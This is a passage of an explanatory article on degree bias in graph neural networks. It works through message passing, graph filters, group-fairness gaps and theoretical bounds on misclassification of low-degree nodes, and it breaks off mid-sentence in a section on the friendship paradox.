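# Degree bias in graph neural networks and its effect on sensitive groups

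## What are graph neural networks, node degree and sensitive attributes?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as people and their friends, papers and their citations, or products that shoppers buy together. It predicts something about an item from that item's data and the data of the items around it. *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field, lists drug discovery, fraud detection and recommendation among the uses. *FairProp* (2026), a paper on removing demographic bias from such models, adds credit scoring and the prediction of criminal reoffending.

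When the items are people, predictions can be unequal in two ways. The models usually do better for people with many links than for people with few. Researchers call this degree bias, because a node's degree is the number of links it has. Predictions can also differ between women and men, or between old and young people. Several papers connect the two inequalities, arguing that the best-connected people spread their characteristics into the predictions made for everyone else. Whether this happens depends on how a model moves information along links.

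### A small social network

A graph consists of nodes and the links (or edges) between them. For example, the nodes could be eight members of an invented professional networking site, with eight links among them. Each node has a feature, or piece of input data, which here is the number of job adverts the member opened last week. It also has a label, the thing to predict, which here is whether the member is looking for a new job. Finally, each node has a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic on which the prediction should not depend, which here is the member's age group. *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives gender, race, age and region as examples of sensitive attributes.

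| Member | Links to | Degree | Age group | Adverts opened | Looking for a job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Chloe, Dev, Emma, Farid, Grace | 6 | younger | 8 | yes |
| Ben | Ana, Chloe | 2 | younger | 5 | yes |
| Chloe | Ana, Ben | 2 | younger | 5 | yes |
| Dev | Ana | 1 | younger | 2 | no |
| Emma | Ana | 1 | older | 4 | yes |
| Farid | Ana | 1 | older | 1 | yes |
| Grace | Ana, Hugo | 2 | older | 1 | no |
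| Hugo | Grace | 1 | older | 0 | no |

### Degree, and why a few nodes have so much of it

Ana has six links and the members have two on average, so she is a high-degree node, or hub. There is no standard threshold for high degree. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) compares the top fifth of nodes by degree with the bottom fifth, while *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (Subramonian, Kang and Sun, 2024) compares the 100 highest-degree nodes in each network with the 100 lowest-degree nodes.

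Real networks have the same lopsided shape on a far larger scale. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2011), in *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, counted the friends of all 721 million people active on Facebook in May 2011. The median was 99 and the mean about 190, but a small minority had many hundreds or thousands, up to Facebook's limit at the time of 5,000. Follows, which don't need the other person's consent, are distributed even more unequally. Smith, Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *A Blue Start*, collected 2.42 billion follows among 36.4 million accounts on the social network Bluesky, as of October 2025. Accounts had a mean of 66 followers, but 13.6 million had none and one had 28 million. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) found that this inequality grew sharply with the influx of users after the 2024 US election.

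When degrees are skewed, a typical node's neighbours are better connected than the node itself, which matters for any model that uses information from neighbours. People with many friends sit at the end of many links, so the person at one end of a randomly chosen Facebook friendship has 635 friends on average, more than three times the mean. (In the small network the figure is 3.25, against a mean of 2.) Ugander and colleagues found that 84% of Facebook users had fewer friends than the median among their own friends.

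One popular explanation of hubs is preferential attachment, in which new nodes link to existing nodes with a probability proportional to the number of links those nodes already have (Holme, 2019, *Rare and everywhere*). In its basic form, this process produces a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree k falls off as k raised to a fixed negative power. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 networks and found that a log-normal curve, which is also broad, fitted at least as well as a power law in 88% of them. Social networks followed a power law weakly at best. Hubs are common under either distribution, but it is doubtful that a result about degree bias applies to friendship networks if it depends on an exact power law.

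### One round of message passing

Graph neural networks use the links through message passing, the step in which each node updates its representation (the list of numbers by which the model describes it) from those of its neighbours. At the start the representation is simply the node's features. Subramonian and colleagues write one round, or layer, as

H_new = σ(H W₁ + P H W₂ + X W₃)

where H holds the current representations, one row per node, and X the original features. P is the graph filter, the matrix that fixes how much weight each neighbour gets. The matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ contain weights that the model learns in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function.

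The calculation for the eight members omits σ and the last term, sets both remaining weights to one half, and uses a plain average over neighbours for P. Ana's six neighbours opened 5, 5, 2, 4, 1 and 1 adverts, an average of 3, so Ana's new value is half of 8 plus half of 3, or 5.5. Dev's only neighbour is Ana, so the neighbour average is Ana's 8, and Dev's new value is half of 2 plus half of 8, or 5. The other rows follow the same calculation.

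| Member | Own value | Average of neighbours | New value | Message under the symmetric filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.03 |
| Ben | 5 | 6.5 | 5.75 | 4.81 |
| Chloe | 5 | 6.5 | 5.75 | 4.81 |
| Dev | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3.27 |
| Emma | 4 | 8 | 6 | 3.27 |
| Farid | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.27 |
| Grace | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| Hugo | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

A working model differs from this example mainly in size. It has hundreds of features per node, learns its weights in training, and usually runs two or three rounds. Each round carries information one link further, so after two rounds Hugo's value includes some of Ana's, by way of Grace. The number of nodes within reach grows fast. A Facebook user with 100 friends had, on average, 27,500 friends of friends.

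### Graph filters

The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal matrix D has the nodes' degrees on its diagonal. The plain average over neighbours is the random-walk filter, **D⁻¹A**. It gives each of node i's neighbours the weight 1/dᵢ, where dᵢ is the degree of i. This weight is also the probability that a walker leaving i along a random link arrives at that neighbour. The weights that each node applies to its neighbours add up to one.

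The symmetric filter, **D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2)**, uses the degrees at both ends of a link, giving the link between i and j a weight of 1/√(dᵢdⱼ). Ana's message to Dev now has weight 1/√6, about 0.41, where the random-walk filter gave it 1. Messages from hubs get less weight under this filter, but the weights on the messages hubs receive add up to more. Ana's incoming weights total 2.09 and Dev's total 0.41. As the last column of the table shows, the combined message Ana receives rises from 3 to 6.03, while the one Dev receives falls from 8 to 3.27.

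*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) made popular a version of this filter that first links every node to itself, so that each node counts among its own neighbours. Dev's degree becomes 2 and Ana's becomes 7, so Dev keeps half of his own value and takes 0.27 of Ana's.

Both filters depend only on the links. In *Graph Attention Networks*, Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) let the model learn the weights instead. A small trained function scores each neighbour from the features of both nodes, and the model rescales the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Ben could then draw nine tenths of the message from Chloe and one tenth from Ana. Veličković and colleagues noted that the mechanism, in its most general form, lets every node attend to every other and ignores the links, so they restricted it to neighbours to make use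 of the graph's structure. A graph transformer lifts that restriction, so Hugo could draw directly on Ana or Farid. Hubs then have no automatic advantage from their links, although Luo and colleagues warn that attention across the whole graph may introduce its own biases.

### Classifying nodes and predicting links

Most of the research on degree bias concerns node classification with few labels. The model is given all the nodes, features and links, but the correct labels for only a few nodes, and must predict the rest. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per subject, which meant 140 of the 2,708 papers in the citation network Cora and 60 of the 19,717 in Pubmed. With so few labels, the links can improve accuracy considerably. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 56% accuracy for a two-layer network that ignored the links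 and 80% for a two-layer graph convolutional network.

In link prediction, the model estimates whether two nodes have, or should have, a link, as when a site suggests new contacts. A common method is to multiply the two nodes' representations entry by entry, add up the products, and predict a link if the total is high. Degree is related to the outcome being predicted, because a pair that includes a high-degree node is more likely to be linked.

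### Homophily and group gaps

Averaging over neighbours helps when linked nodes tend to share the label being predicted, a tendency called label homophily. We can measure it as the share of each node's neighbours that have the same label as that node, averaged over all nodes. Ana is looking for a job, and so are four of her six neighbours, so her share is 0.67. The average over all eight members is 0.77.

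Sensitive homophily is the same quantity computed on the sensitive attribute, and Luo and colleagues stress that the two can differ. Half of Ana's neighbours are in her age group, and the average over the whole network is 0.63. Such figures are informative mainly when compared with what random linking would give. On Facebook, 84% of friendships linked people in the same country, far more than expected by chance, and people strongly preferred friends of their own age. There was almost no homophily by gender, as women made up 51.8% of women's friends and 51.3% of men's. Yet women had more friends than men, with an average of 198 against 172. A group can therefore differ in degree without favouring its own members, so degree differences and sensitive homophily are separate explanations of unequal predictions.

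The usual measures of a group gap compare rates of positive predictions. Let ŷ be the prediction, y the true label and s the sensitive attribute, coded 0 or 1. The statistical parity gap is

ΔSP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|

and the equal opportunity gap restricts the comparison to nodes whose true label is positive:

ΔEO = |P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|

Suppose the site predicts "looking for a job" for every member whose value after the round of averaging is at least 5. It picks Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Emma, which is all four younger members and one of the four older ones, so ΔSP is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Among the members who are looking for a job, it finds all three younger ones but misses Farid, one of the two older ones, so ΔEO is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

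ΔSP and ΔEO measure different things. A perfect model would pick three of the four younger members and two of the four older ones, giving a ΔSP of 0.25 and a ΔEO of zero. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) justifies using ΔEO on the grounds that the sensitive attribute may have a real bearing on the outcome in many settings. A gap in the output also does not prove that message passing caused it. If the site applies the cut-off of 5 to the raw advert counts, with no network, it picks Ana, Ben and Chloe. ΔSP is again 0.75, and ΔEO rises to 1.

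### Three claims that run together

Papers on this subject often fail to distinguish between the claims that models predict hubs more accurately, that hubs influence other nodes more, and that models treat sensitive groups differently. The small network, whose numbers were chosen for illustration, shows all three effects together and shows that they are distinct.

The site's predictions are wrong for Dev and Farid, who have one link each, and right for everyone with two or more. *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) illustrates the same pattern with a model that predicts occupations, which does better on a well-connected music producer than on a painter or a conductor with few links.

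Influence is how much other nodes' representations change when one node's features change. If Ana opens one more advert, the new values of her six neighbours rise by 2.25 in total. If Hugo does, only Grace's value rises, by 0.25. These amounts don't depend on whether the prediction for Ana is correct. If Ana were a recruiter who reads adverts as part of her job, her advert count would be misleading, but it would affect her neighbours' values just as much.

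Group gaps depend on who belongs to which group. If Dev and Farid swapped ages, every degree, representation and error would stay the same, because age is not one of the features. But ΔSP would fall from 0.75 to 0.25, and ΔEO from 0.5 to 0.25.

Even explanations of degree bias alone mix up the first two statements. Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 38 papers on degree bias and sorted the papers' explanations into eleven hypotheses. The most common, in 21 papers, is that low-degree nodes have too little or too noisy information around them, which is about accuracy. Seven papers hold that hubs dominate message passing during training, and five hold that hubs' influence on other nodes grows with the number of layers. The survey found that many of the papers do not test their hypotheses rigorously and that some of the hypotheses contradict each other.

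Subramonian and colleagues expect degree bias to harm people with few links in a network. A model that sorts papers by topic will misclassify rarely cited papers more often, and their authors may go without credit in studies that rely on the sorting. Junior researchers, who have few co-authors so far, may get poorer assessments as possible collaborators. Makers of new or niche products and people who write short or standalone websites face the same problem when a model categorizes their work. When a model is used for surveillance, though, better predictions would reduce the privacy of people with few links.

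All of these people are defined by their position in the network, not by gender or age. Junior researchers are no doubt younger on average than senior ones, but whether a model's errors affect one age group more than another has to be measured. Subramonian and colleagues caution that correcting degree bias does not necessarily bring equal opportunity for protected social groups.

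## Do well-connected nodes get better predictions, and why?

On most networks that researchers have tested, graph neural networks classify nodes with several links more accurately than nodes with one or two. The gap is widest among nodes with very few links, disappears on some networks, and can reverse when the task is to predict links. According to the most detailed theoretical treatment, the gap arises because high-degree nodes usually have neighbours that indicate the right answer, and enough different neighbours for their errors to average out.

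### Accuracy by degree

Tang, Yao and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic study of the gap in *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained graph convolutional networks on the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed and on a network of Reddit posts, using Kipf and Welling's settings, and plotted the error rate against degree. The error rate fell markedly as degree rose at the low end of the range, where almost all nodes are. In Cora, 96.45% of nodes have ten links or fewer, as do 97.53% in Citeseer. So the gap is mostly between ordinary papers, such as those with one link and those with five.

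Kipf and Welling's settings provide very few labels, which could itself disadvantage poorly connected nodes. Subramonian and colleagues used far more labels. They trained three-layer graph neural networks with random-walk, symmetric and attention filters on eight graphs: two each of citations, co-authors, Amazon products bought together, and Wikipedia pages. In each graph they set aside 1,000 nodes for testing and 500 for validation and trained on the rest, which was 2,730 of 4,230 nodes in their version of Citeseer. They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds and measured the test loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. On six of the eight graphs, high-degree nodes generally had a lower loss than low-degree nodes whichever filter the model used, so a shortage of labels cannot be the whole explanation.

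Scores for individual degrees show more precisely where the gap lies. *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* reports them for the baseline for a new method, an ordinary graph attention network on Pubmed.

| Degree | Test nodes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 483 | 0.836 |
| 2 | 153 | 0.882 |
| 3 | 79 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 35 | 0.886 |
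| 6 | 28 | 0.857 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.929 |

The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rises by 0.10 between nodes with one link and nodes with three, and has no steady trend after that. The last few groups are too small to support any conclusion on their own, since a single error among 14 nodes moves the score by 0.07. Pooled together, the 196 nodes with three to seven links have a score of about 0.91, against 0.84 for the nodes with one link.

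Comparing low-degree nodes with all nodes, rather than with high-degree nodes, can make the gap almost invisible. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how to protect graph neural networks against tampering, but it also reports accuracy on intact networks. A graph convolutional network classified 83.4% of all test nodes in Cora correctly and 83.2% of those with at most five links. The figures were 71.3% and 70.1% for Citeseer, and 86.0% and 85.8% for Pubmed. The figures in each pair are close partly because most nodes have five links or fewer, so both cover largely the same nodes. If nine nodes in ten were in the low-degree group, the 1.2-point difference on Citeseer would imply a gap of 12 points between low-degree nodes and the rest, and the 0.2-point difference on Cora would imply a gap of 2 points.

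How a model combines the features of a node's neighbours also matters. Another model that Fang and colleagues tested takes the median of these features instead of a weighted average. On Cora, its accuracy was 0.4 points higher on low-degree nodes than on all nodes, but on Pubmed it was 0.7 points lower.

Hoang, Jeon and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation*, found that a basic graph transformer misclassified low-degree nodes more often on two Amazon product networks, Computers and Photo, even though its nodes can draw on other nodes without a link. For each product category, they compared the share of its products that the model classified correctly among the best-connected fifth of nodes with the share among the worst-connected fifth. The absolute differences averaged 16.4 percentage points on Computers and 10.6 on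 Photo. For a graph attention network, which uses only neighbours, the averages were 18.3 and 11.5, but the differences between the two models are within the variation between runs. The transformer still receives information about the links indirectly, through extra input features that encode each node's position in the graph.

### Networks and tasks without the gap

Xia and colleagues describe the gap as typical of node classification, and contrast a celebrity with many followers with an average person who has few. But hubs had no clear advantage on the two Wikipedia networks that Subramonian and colleagues tested, chameleon and squirrel. In both networks, the nodes are pages, the links are hyperlinks, and the task is to predict which of five levels a page's daily traffic falls into.

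Both networks are heterophilic, meaning that linked nodes tend to have different labels. A busy page may link mostly to quiet ones. More neighbours then add more features from the wrong classes, which does not make the page easier to classify. Subramonian and colleagues included these two networks as a contrast to the other six, and they cite a 2024 benchmark study that found lower performance for high-degree nodes under heterophily. Two networks from one source are weak evidence for a general rule, but the exception fits the theory.

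The pattern in node classification does not always hold for link prediction. *Degree-Related Bias in Link Prediction* (Wang and Derr, 2022) examined whether prediction quality varies with degree in this task. According to *Networked Inequality* (Subramonian, Sagun and Sun, 2023), it found that low-degree nodes often received better predictions than high-degree nodes.

It is hard to tell whether well-connected nodes get better predictions, partly because the usual measures of link prediction depend on degree even when the model has learned nothing. Wang and Derr showed this for a recommender with random initial weights, and *A Topological Perspective on Demystifying GNN-Based Link Prediction Performance* (2023) treats an untrained model as one that picks each candidate with equal probability. Suppose such a model recommends 10 of 1,000 candidates to each user. On average, 0.1% of the recommendations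 will be correct for a user with one link still to find and 5% for a user with 50, even though the model finds 1% of the missing links for both.

Even a perfect model can score differently on low-degree and high-degree nodes. Suppose it recommends 10 links to each of two users, one with a single missing link and the other with 50. It would find 100% of the first user's missing links but only 20% of the second's. However, only 10% of the first user's recommendations would be correct, compared with 100% of the second's. Whether low-degree nodes appear to get better predictions can therefore depend on the measure as much as on the model.

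High overall scores may also reflect little more than a model's ability to recognize well-connected nodes, because of how test pairs are chosen. In a common test, the model must distinguish real links from random pairs of unlinked nodes. Real links mostly end at well-connected nodes, as the Facebook figures illustrated, while random pairs mostly consist of poorly connected ones. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* that a method that uses only degree can score almost optimally on this test.

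Contrary to the reversal, *Disentangling Node Attributes from Graph Topology for Improved Generalizability in Link Prediction* (2023) reports worse link predictions for low-degree nodes on ogbl-ddi, a benchmark network of drug interactions. That experiment used a simple neural network without message passing, so the result does not directly contradict Wang and Derr. The direction of degree bias in link prediction remains unsettled.

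### Eleven explanations

Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 38 papers on degree bias in node classification that cite Tang and colleagues. The table lists the explanations these papers offer, how many papers offer each, and what Subramonian and colleagues concluded from their own theorems and experiments. Some papers offer more than one explanation.

| | Explanation | Papers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
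| H1 | Low-degree nodes have too little or too noisy information around them | 21 | supported |
| H2 | Hubs have more influence on training | 7 | supported |
| H3 | Hubs have more influence on other nodes as the number of layers grows | 5 | doubtful |
| H4 | Randomly chosen training nodes are more likely to influence predictions for hubs | 3 | supported |
| H5 | Representations of hubs cluster more tightly around the centre of their class, or are easier to separate by class | 3 | supported |
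| H6 | Hubs have more neighbours with their own label | 2 | supported |
| H7 | Models may fail to distinguish nodes with different degrees | 1 | doubtful |
| H8 | Low-degree training nodes represent the classes unevenly | 1 | none |
| H9 | Hubs are more likely to have labels in training | 1 | none |
| H10 | Representations of hubs vary more | 1 | doubtful |
| H11 | Low-degree nodes are more likely to enter the samples that some models use | 1 | none |

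The counts show how popular an explanation is, not how strong its evidence is. Only three of the 38 papers derive a mathematical link between a node's degree and its training and test error. Some of this work assumes a random-graph model in which all nodes of a class have nearly the same degree when the graph is large, so the model is poorly suited to studying differences in degree.

Tang and colleagues, who proposed H2 and H4, found that nodes with more links are much more likely to have a neighbour among the labelled nodes the model learns from. If labels are assigned at random, the size of this effect depends on the share of nodes that have them. In Kipf and Welling's settings, about 5% of Cora's nodes have labels, so a node with one link has a 5% chance of a labelled neighbour and a node with ten links has a 41% chance. On Pubmed, where only 0.3% of nodes have labels, the chances are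 0.3% and 3%. Labelled neighbours are too rare there to explain much of the gap, although a two-layer network also reaches labels two links away.

H7 is easier to test. The Weisfeiler–Leman procedure colours each node according to its features and its neighbours' colours, and repeats until the grouping is stable. Message-passing networks cannot distinguish two nodes with the same final colour, so their training accuracy cannot exceed that of a classifier that assigns each colour its most common label. Subramonian and colleagues found that this maximum was often close to 100% and that the networks reached it with all three filters. The networks could tell the nodes apart well enough, so the gap on new nodes must have another cause. As for H3, the gap already appears with three layers, so it does not require a deep network.

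H5 and H10 appear to contradict each other because representations that cluster tightly cannot also vary more. The theorems explain how researchers could arrive at both.

### Theorem 1: from scores to errors

Before it makes a prediction, a classifier gives each node a score for every class. Take a node i whose true class is c, and a wrong class c′. The model prefers the wrong class if the difference

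D = score for c′ − score for c

is positive. The analysis keeps the links and labels fixed and treats the features as random. Each node's features are an independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the node's class. D is then a random quantity with a mean and a variance.

Suppose that the mean of D is negative, so that the model favours the correct class on average. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result about how often a random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount, then yields Theorem 1:

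P(D > 0) ≤ 1 / (1 + R), where R = (mean of D)² / (variance of D).

R is large when the average score difference is large compared with its random variation. For example, if the average is two standard deviations below zero, R is 4 and the probability of preferring the wrong class is at most 1/5. With several wrong classes, the total probability of error is at most the sum of their bounds. Theorem 1 holds for any classifier, including one that ignores the links.

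### Theorem 2: the random-walk filter

To connect R with degree, Subramonian and colleagues simplify the graph neural network by removing the nonlinear functions between layers. With the random-walk filter, a network with L layers then computes a sum of L + 1 terms. The first depends on the node's own features, the next on the average features of its neighbours, the next on the average at the end of two-step random walks, and so on. Each term has its own learned weights. Theorem 2 states that

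R ≥ (β₀ + β₁ + … + β_L)² / [M (L + 1)(α₀ + α₁ + … + α_L)].

The prediction homogeneity at l steps, β_l, is the expected contribution to D from the node where an l-step random walk from i ends. It is strongly negative if most of the nodes where the walk may end have features that the model associates with the correct class. This is likely when neighbours share the node's label, as in H6. It is also likely when the neighbours were training nodes, as in H4, because the model tends to classify training nodes correctly by a wide margin.

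The collision probability α_l is the probability that two independent l-step random walks from i end at the same node. A weighted average of independent quantities with equal variance has that variance times the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/d when d quantities are weighted equally. In the l-step term, the weights are the probabilities that a walk ends at each node, so the sum of their squares is the collision probability. When this probability is low, the model averages over many different nodes, which removes more of the noise.

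M is an upper limit on the variance that any one node's features contribute. The factor L + 1 accounts for errors that may reinforce each other because the same node's features can appear in several terms.

In the small professional network from the previous section, Ana has six links, so two one-step walks from her end at the same member with probability 1/6. Hugo's only link is to Grace, so two one-step walks from him always end at her. In general, two one-step walks from a node with d links collide with probability 1/d, so collisions are less likely for nodes with more links.

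At two steps this is no longer guaranteed. Walks from Dev go through Ana and spread evenly over Ana's six neighbours, so they collide with probability 1/6. Three of Ana's neighbours have no other link and the other three have only one, so walks from Ana return to Ana three times out of four and collide with probability 0.58. Ana still has the lower total over zero, one and two steps, 1.75 against Dev's 2.17, but a hub whose neighbours have few other links gains less diversity than its degree suggests. For deeper networks, Subramonian and colleagues therefore rely on measurements, in which the reciprocal of the total collision probability generally rose strongly with degree.

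### How much each extra neighbour helps

With one layer, α₀ is 1, because two walks of zero steps never leave the node, and α₁ is 1/d. The bound becomes

R ≥ (β²/M) / [2(1 + 1/d)],

where β is the sum of β₀ and β₁. If β²/M is 8 for every node, so that nodes differ only in degree, the bounds are as follows.

| Degree | R is at least | Probability of error is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
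| 2 | 2.67 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 3.64 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 0.20 |

The bound stays at or above 0.20 however many neighbours a node has. Of the possible improvement from 0.33 to 0.20, more than 60% comes with the second and third neighbours and nearly 90% with the first ten. Adding neighbours averages out only the neighbours' noise, so the noise in the node's own features remains and eventually makes up nearly all of the total. This matches the shape of the Pubmed results, where scores rise up to degree three and then level off. However, the value of 8 is only an illustration, and the bound does not predict actual error rates.

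Giving a node's own features a separate term also narrows the gap between high- and low-degree nodes, because that term has the same variance for every node. Subramonian and colleagues call such terms residual connections and note that they reduce disparities in diversity, whereas linking each node to itself increases those disparities.

Prediction homogeneity can matter more than degree. If β is twice as large for a node with one link, β²/M is 32 and the bound on its error is 0.11, lower than for any hub in the table. If β is half as large for a hub, β²/M is 2 and the bound stays at 0.50 or above no matter how many links the hub has. So a paper with a single link to a very typical paper in its field may be easier to classify than a survey with links to several fields. The same reasoning applies to chameleon and squirrel, where hubs have more diverse neighbourhoods but lose their advantage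 because those neighbourhoods do not indicate the right class more clearly.

### Theorem 3: the symmetric filter

With the symmetric filter, the weight of node j in node i's score after l steps is the random-walk weight multiplied by √(dᵢ/dⱼ). Theorem 3 therefore has the same form as Theorem 2, except that nodes with many links count for less. Node j's contribution is multiplied by 1/√dⱼ in the prediction homogeneity and by 1/dⱼ in the collision probability. The factor √dᵢ multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation of D, so it cancels out of R.

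The two filters therefore disadvantage low-degree nodes in different ways. We can compare a node with one link to a hub with 100, assuming that each of their neighbours has four links and the same expected features. This comparison covers only the part of D that comes from direct neighbours.

| | Random-walk: mean | Random-walk: standard deviation | Symmetric: mean | Symmetric: standard deviation |
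|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 links | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The means are in units of one neighbour's expected contribution, and the standard deviations are in units of the noise in one neighbour's contribution. Under the random-walk filter, both nodes have the same mean, but the low-degree node has ten times the hub's noise. Under the symmetric filter, both have the same noise, but the low-degree node's mean is a tenth of the hub's, which leaves it close to the boundary between the classes. Under both filters, the low-degree node's ratio of mean to noise is a tenth of the hub's.

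Subramonian and colleagues found both patterns in the representations their networks learned. On Citeseer with the random-walk filter, the 100 lowest-degree and 100 highest-degree nodes had similar centres, but the low-degree nodes were more spread out. With the symmetric filter, the low-degree nodes lay closer to the boundaries and were either less spread out than the high-degree nodes or about equally so.

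H5 and H10 are compatible because they apply to different filters. Hubs cluster more tightly under the random-walk filter, as H5 states. Under the symmetric filter, their representations can vary more, as H10 states, but their average distance from the decision boundary grows in proportion, so the extra variation doesn't make errors more likely. It is therefore neither a cause of degree bias nor evidence against it. Separately, training with the symmetric filter adjusts the loss of low-degree nodes more slowly than that of hubs.

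### What the theorems leave open

All three theorems give upper bounds on the probability of error, so they do not show that a node with a higher bound is misclassified more often. The bound can also be far above the actual probability. If D is normally distributed with a mean two standard deviations below zero, the probability of error is 2.3%, while the bound in Theorem 1 is 20%. Subramonian and colleagues point out that a similar lower bound would require further assumptions about the distribution. Their statement that hubs "tend to have a lower probability of misclassification" therefore depends on their experiments as well as on the proofs.

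The requirement that the model favour the correct class on average excludes nodes whose neighbourhoods mislead the model. For such a node, the mean of D is positive, and the same inequality shows that the probability of a correct prediction is at most 1/(1 + R). Lower noise then makes the wrong answer more certain. For example, an economist who publishes almost entirely with physicists will look more like a physicist with each additional co-author. More links can therefore increase errors, which may be why some hubs do worse under heterophily.

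Assuming that features are independent within a class probably overstates the benefit of extra neighbours. Papers that cite each other often share authors, methods and vocabulary as well as a general subject, so the noise in their features does not fully average out. The improvement would then level off even earlier than in the one-layer example.

The proofs also apply only to neural networks without nonlinear functions between layers, although the predicted patterns appeared in experiments with ordinary nonlinear ones. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that Theorem 2 may extend to attention filters if low-degree nodes generally receive less attention. They did not test directed networks or networks with several types of links. Their analysis also does not cover graph transformers, so it does not explain the gap that Hoang and colleagues found on the Amazon networks.

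Nearly all the evidence compares nodes as they occur in existing networks. Hubs differ from other nodes in their neighbours' labels, their distance from training nodes and often their subject matter, so a plot of error against degree also reflects these differences. For example, low-degree nodes on Citeseer are concentrated in a few classes. A 2023 paper by Han, Liu and colleagues, which Subramonian and colleagues discuss, found that a measure of proximity to labelled nodes was more strongly associated with performance than degree was. Subramonian and colleagues regard the diversity of a node's neighbourhood as more fundamental than its degree. If they are right, adding links to a poorly connected node will improve its predictions only when the new neighbours are informative and differ from its existing ones.

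## In what sense do high-degree nodes dominate message passing?

High-degree nodes can dominate message passing in two senses. Their features can affect the representations of many other nodes, and they can have a large effect on the weights that the model learns in training. The size of each effect depends on the graph filter and on how many links the high-degree nodes' neighbours have. A node's influence depends on the messages it sends, so neither effect follows from the accuracy results in the previous section, which depend on the messages a node receives.

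### Row sums and column sums

The entry in row i and column j of a graph filter is the weight that node i gives to node j's message. The sum of row i is therefore the total weight of the messages node i receives, and the sum of column j is the total weight of the messages node j sends. Under the random-walk filter, node i gives each of its dᵢ neighbours the weight 1/dᵢ, so every row sums to one. The column sum of node j is

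cⱼ = Σ 1/dᵢ, added up over the neighbours i of j.

Take a star, in which a hub has links to four leaves and the leaves have no other links.

| Weight given by | to the hub | to leaf 1 | to leaf 2 | to leaf 3 | to leaf 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Each leaf | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Column sum | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | |

The hub has four times as many links as a leaf but 16 times the column sum, because it is the only source of every leaf's message, while each leaf supplies only a quarter of the hub's. The column sums always add up to the number of nodes, here five, so a node can be above the average of one only if others are below it.

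A hub's column sum is large when its neighbours have few links of their own, so a high degree alone is not enough. If ten people all know one another, each has nine links but a column sum of only 9 × 1/9 = 1. In the small professional network from the first section, Dev and Hugo have one link each, but Dev's column sum is 1/6 because he is one of Ana's six neighbours, and Hugo's is 1/2 because he is one of Grace's two. Ana's column sum is 4.5. When she opened one more advert, her neighbours' values rose by a total of 2.25, half her column sum, because the update in that example gave neighbours a weight of one half.

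The symmetric filter gives a link the same weight in both directions, so each node's row sum equals its column sum. In the star, every link has weight 1/√4 = 1/2, so the sums are 2 for the hub and 1/2 for each leaf. If every node is also linked to itself, as in Kipf and Welling's version, the sums are 1.46 for the hub and 0.82 for each leaf, a ratio of less than two. Attention weights add up to one in each row, like random-walk weights, but their column sums depend on what the model learns.

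### The friendship paradox

Neighbours over-represent hubs because a node with d links is a neighbour d times. Suppose we list the nodes at both ends of every link. A node of degree d appears d times in the list and contributes d each time, so the average degree in the list is

Σd² / Σd = E[d²] / E[d] = E[d] + Var(d) / E[d],

where E is the average over nodes and Var the variance. This exceeds the mean degree unless all nodes have the same degree. The sociologist Scott Feld described the result in 1991, and it has become known as the friendship paradox: on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. In the small network the mean degree is 2 and the variance 2.5, so the average at the end of a link is 2 + 2.5/2 = 3.25.

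Message passing involves a slightly different average, the local mean, which first averages the degrees of each node's neighbours and then averages the results over all nodes. The random-walk filter performs the first of these steps when the feature is degree. *Interventions with Inversity in Unknown Networks Can Help Regulate Contagion* (2021) distinguishes the local mean from E[d²]/E[d], which it calls the global mean. In the small network the local mean is 4.125, higher than the global mean, because three members have Ana as their only neighbour. The local mean can't be lower than the mean degree, since each link between i and j adds dᵢ/dⱼ + dⱼ/dᵢ, which is at least 2, to the total. Unlike the global mean, it depends on who links to whom as well as on the degrees.

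Both results are about averages and do not hold for every node. Ana, for example, has six links, while her neighbours have 1.5 on average. *Friendship-paradox paradox* (2025) points out that the averages also do not determine how many nodes have better-connected neighbours. In the small network, seven of the eight nodes do, but a few extreme hubs can raise the average in a network where most nodes are at least as well connected as their neighbours.

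The same reasoning applies to other characteristics. For any feature x, the average at the end of a link differs from the average over nodes by

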